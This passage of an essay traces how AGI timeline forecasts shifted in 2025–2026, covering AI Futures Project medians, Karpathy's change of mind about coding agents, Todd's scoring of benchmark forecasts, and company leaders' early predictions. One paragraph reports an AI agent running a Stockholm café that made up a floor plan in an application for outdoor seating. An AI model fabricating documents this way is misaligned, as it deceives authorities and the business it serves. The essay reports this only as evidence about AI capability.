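These forecasters also influenced one another. In August 2025, Kokotajlo announced a median of the end of 2029, the day after talking with Greenblatt about timelines, according to the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. Lifland had moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the group's older model and what he called "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. Three people moving their forecasts later in the same half-year was therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would have been.

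Wiblin gives two further reasons for the pessimism of 2025. Much of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone asks a question. And training on mathematics and code had not made the models much better at messier tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this limited improvement on messier tasks had led him to push back his forecast, because it closed off one route to very fast progress.

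That was a sound reason to update. If training on checkable problems had quickly improved everything else, human-level AI would probably have been close, so the fact that it didn't favoured later dates. This is also much broader evidence than a failure on one kind of puzzle, because it concerns what a whole training method can do.

### Karpathy's reversal and the earlier dates of 2026

Opinion had already changed by the time Wiblin published his explanation. Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code himself in November 2025 to having agents write about 80% of it in December. He thought Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

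He changed his mind about the usefulness of coding agents but, according to The Decoder, still found many faults in their judgement. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They didn't ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies, and they might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He did not give a new date for AGI when he described the change, and an agent he would hire as an employee could still be years away.

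Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, draws a similar lesson from the success of Claude Opus 4.5, which impressed many programmers that winter. He saw no progress on continual learning or the other abilities that experts had said were missing, but more data and computing power had made errors at each step rarer, until giving the model a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. A missing ability can therefore stop being an obstacle to a particular kind of work even while models still lack it, so a lasting failure counts for much only if it is relevant to the milestone.

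In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, citing better data on time horizons as one of the main reasons. Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months and Lifland every four and a half, down from a median estimate of five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. The group also cited Claude Code's revenue, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

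Wiblin's own timeline had become about a year shorter by July. He listed five surprises that favoured an earlier date:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected them.
- Revenue had grown even faster than he expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.
- Claude Mythos had put the best models about three months ahead of the trend.
- Longer thinking had turned out to be cheaper than he feared. An analysis by Redwood Research found that AI did METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share was not rising.

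The last point reversed part of what he had said in January. As evidence on the other side, he cited AI's poor results at messy work, including those of an AI agent that manages a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier. It also made up a floor plan when it applied for outdoor seating, and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

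Wiblin added that he would update a great deal if businesses like this began to make a profit and compete with human managers. He reasoned as the calculation implies a forecaster should, by counting a lasting failure as evidence for a later date and saying in advance what result would move him towards an earlier one.

The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues concede that even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied. A result that unexpected can justify a large change, whereas one more failed puzzle cannot, because almost everyone expects it. But a surprise should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one date than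 another, and a forecaster who doubts METR's partly redacted evidence should make a smaller change.

None of these forecasters cited a study of reasoning puzzles as a reason to move a forecast earlier or later. They mostly cited time horizons, revenue, costs, the speed of research and corrections to their own models. Leaving out puzzle studies is defensible for software, because a model that reasons badly also fails METR's tasks, so counting a puzzle study as well as the model's time horizon would partly count the same weakness twice. The omission is less defensible for work that METR doesn't measure, such as running a café, where failures can add information that the usual trends miss.

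### The 2034 date in the press

Newspapers reported the AI Futures Project's December model as a retreat. The Independent gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence and compared it with the 2027 scenario. Superintelligence in the model is a much higher standard than AGI, so 2034 is not a new date for AGI. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

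Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was December 2030, not the 2034 that The Independent printed beside his remarks. The project's website showed results with Lifland's settings by default, and the AI Futures Project lists The Independent among several newspapers that treated those results as Kokotajlo's view.

Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035, confusingly later than the website's 2034 date for superintelligence. The website calculated that date by setting every input to its median, which can give a very different answer from the median of thousands of simulated runs with varying inputs. Lifland also adjusts the model's results for things it leaves out.

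In April, the group moved its median forecasts for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half. An article in Observer (2026) that cites data from that month still said the group had pushed its AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032.

### Who forecast well

The best check on forecasts for a single year comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median predictions with what happened.

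| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

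The forecasters overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions caused the miss, but if OpenAI's later review is right, probably no model could have reached the 88% they forecast without having seen the answers.

Respondents with short and long timelines predicted benchmark scores a year ahead about equally well, so accuracy on those predictions doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones. Revenue is evidence against the second half of that remark, because even a group with very short timelines expected only about half of what companies earned.

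The LEAP panel did worse on a test of hard programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, compared with three for the previous best models combined, so the advance was smaller than it looks in percentages. The institute had found similar underestimates on three older benchmarks.

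Benjamin Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, scored his own and others' forecasts in October 2026. He had predicted in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panel members expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion in July.

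Todd found that AI experts had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it even more. Superforecasters have a good record on world events, but so far they have not matched it on AI benchmarks, which is a reason to give less weight to their median forecast of 2047 for AGI.

The most extreme miss was in mathematics. The AI Impacts respondents' median forecast for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054, almost 30 years away. Less than two years after the survey, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast Schmidt made in July 2025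 "pure fantasy".

Marcus had also dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, though it also sometimes predicted slower progress than occurred. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario's dramatic final stages have yet to happen, so its record does not confirm them.

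Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, and so can come shortly before much larger gains. These mistakes suggest that a forecaster who sees AI fail 98% of a new test should look at how fast the success rate is growing before deciding that the ability is missing.

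However, forecasters' underestimates were mostly about benchmarks and revenue. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The underestimates are therefore a reason to expect faster progress on tasks that a program can score, but a much weaker reason to expect it in the wider economy.

### The company leaders' early misses

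The company leaders, by contrast, predicted progress slightly too early. By Todd's scoring, anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Jensen Huang made one such promise when he called 2025 "the year of AI agents" (Fortune, 2025). For programmers like Karpathy, that came true only in the last weeks of the year. In January 2026, according to Observer, Dario Amodei said the industry was six to 12 months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish. That range ends a month from now. Yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so his forecast will probably prove too early as well.

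Anthropic made the most exact forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official statement of March 2025, in which the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology. There are still some months left before that deadline, and Claude has arguably met the standard in mathematics. It seems a long way from doing so in biology, since Anthropic itself reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is bad at telling which technical details matter.

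Anthropic made this forecast 22 months before January 2027. If its error is proportional to the ones Todd found, powerful AI could take up to three times that long, arriving by September 2030 at the latest. But Todd derived his rule from only 18 months of progress, and nobody has tested it on longer-range forecasts.
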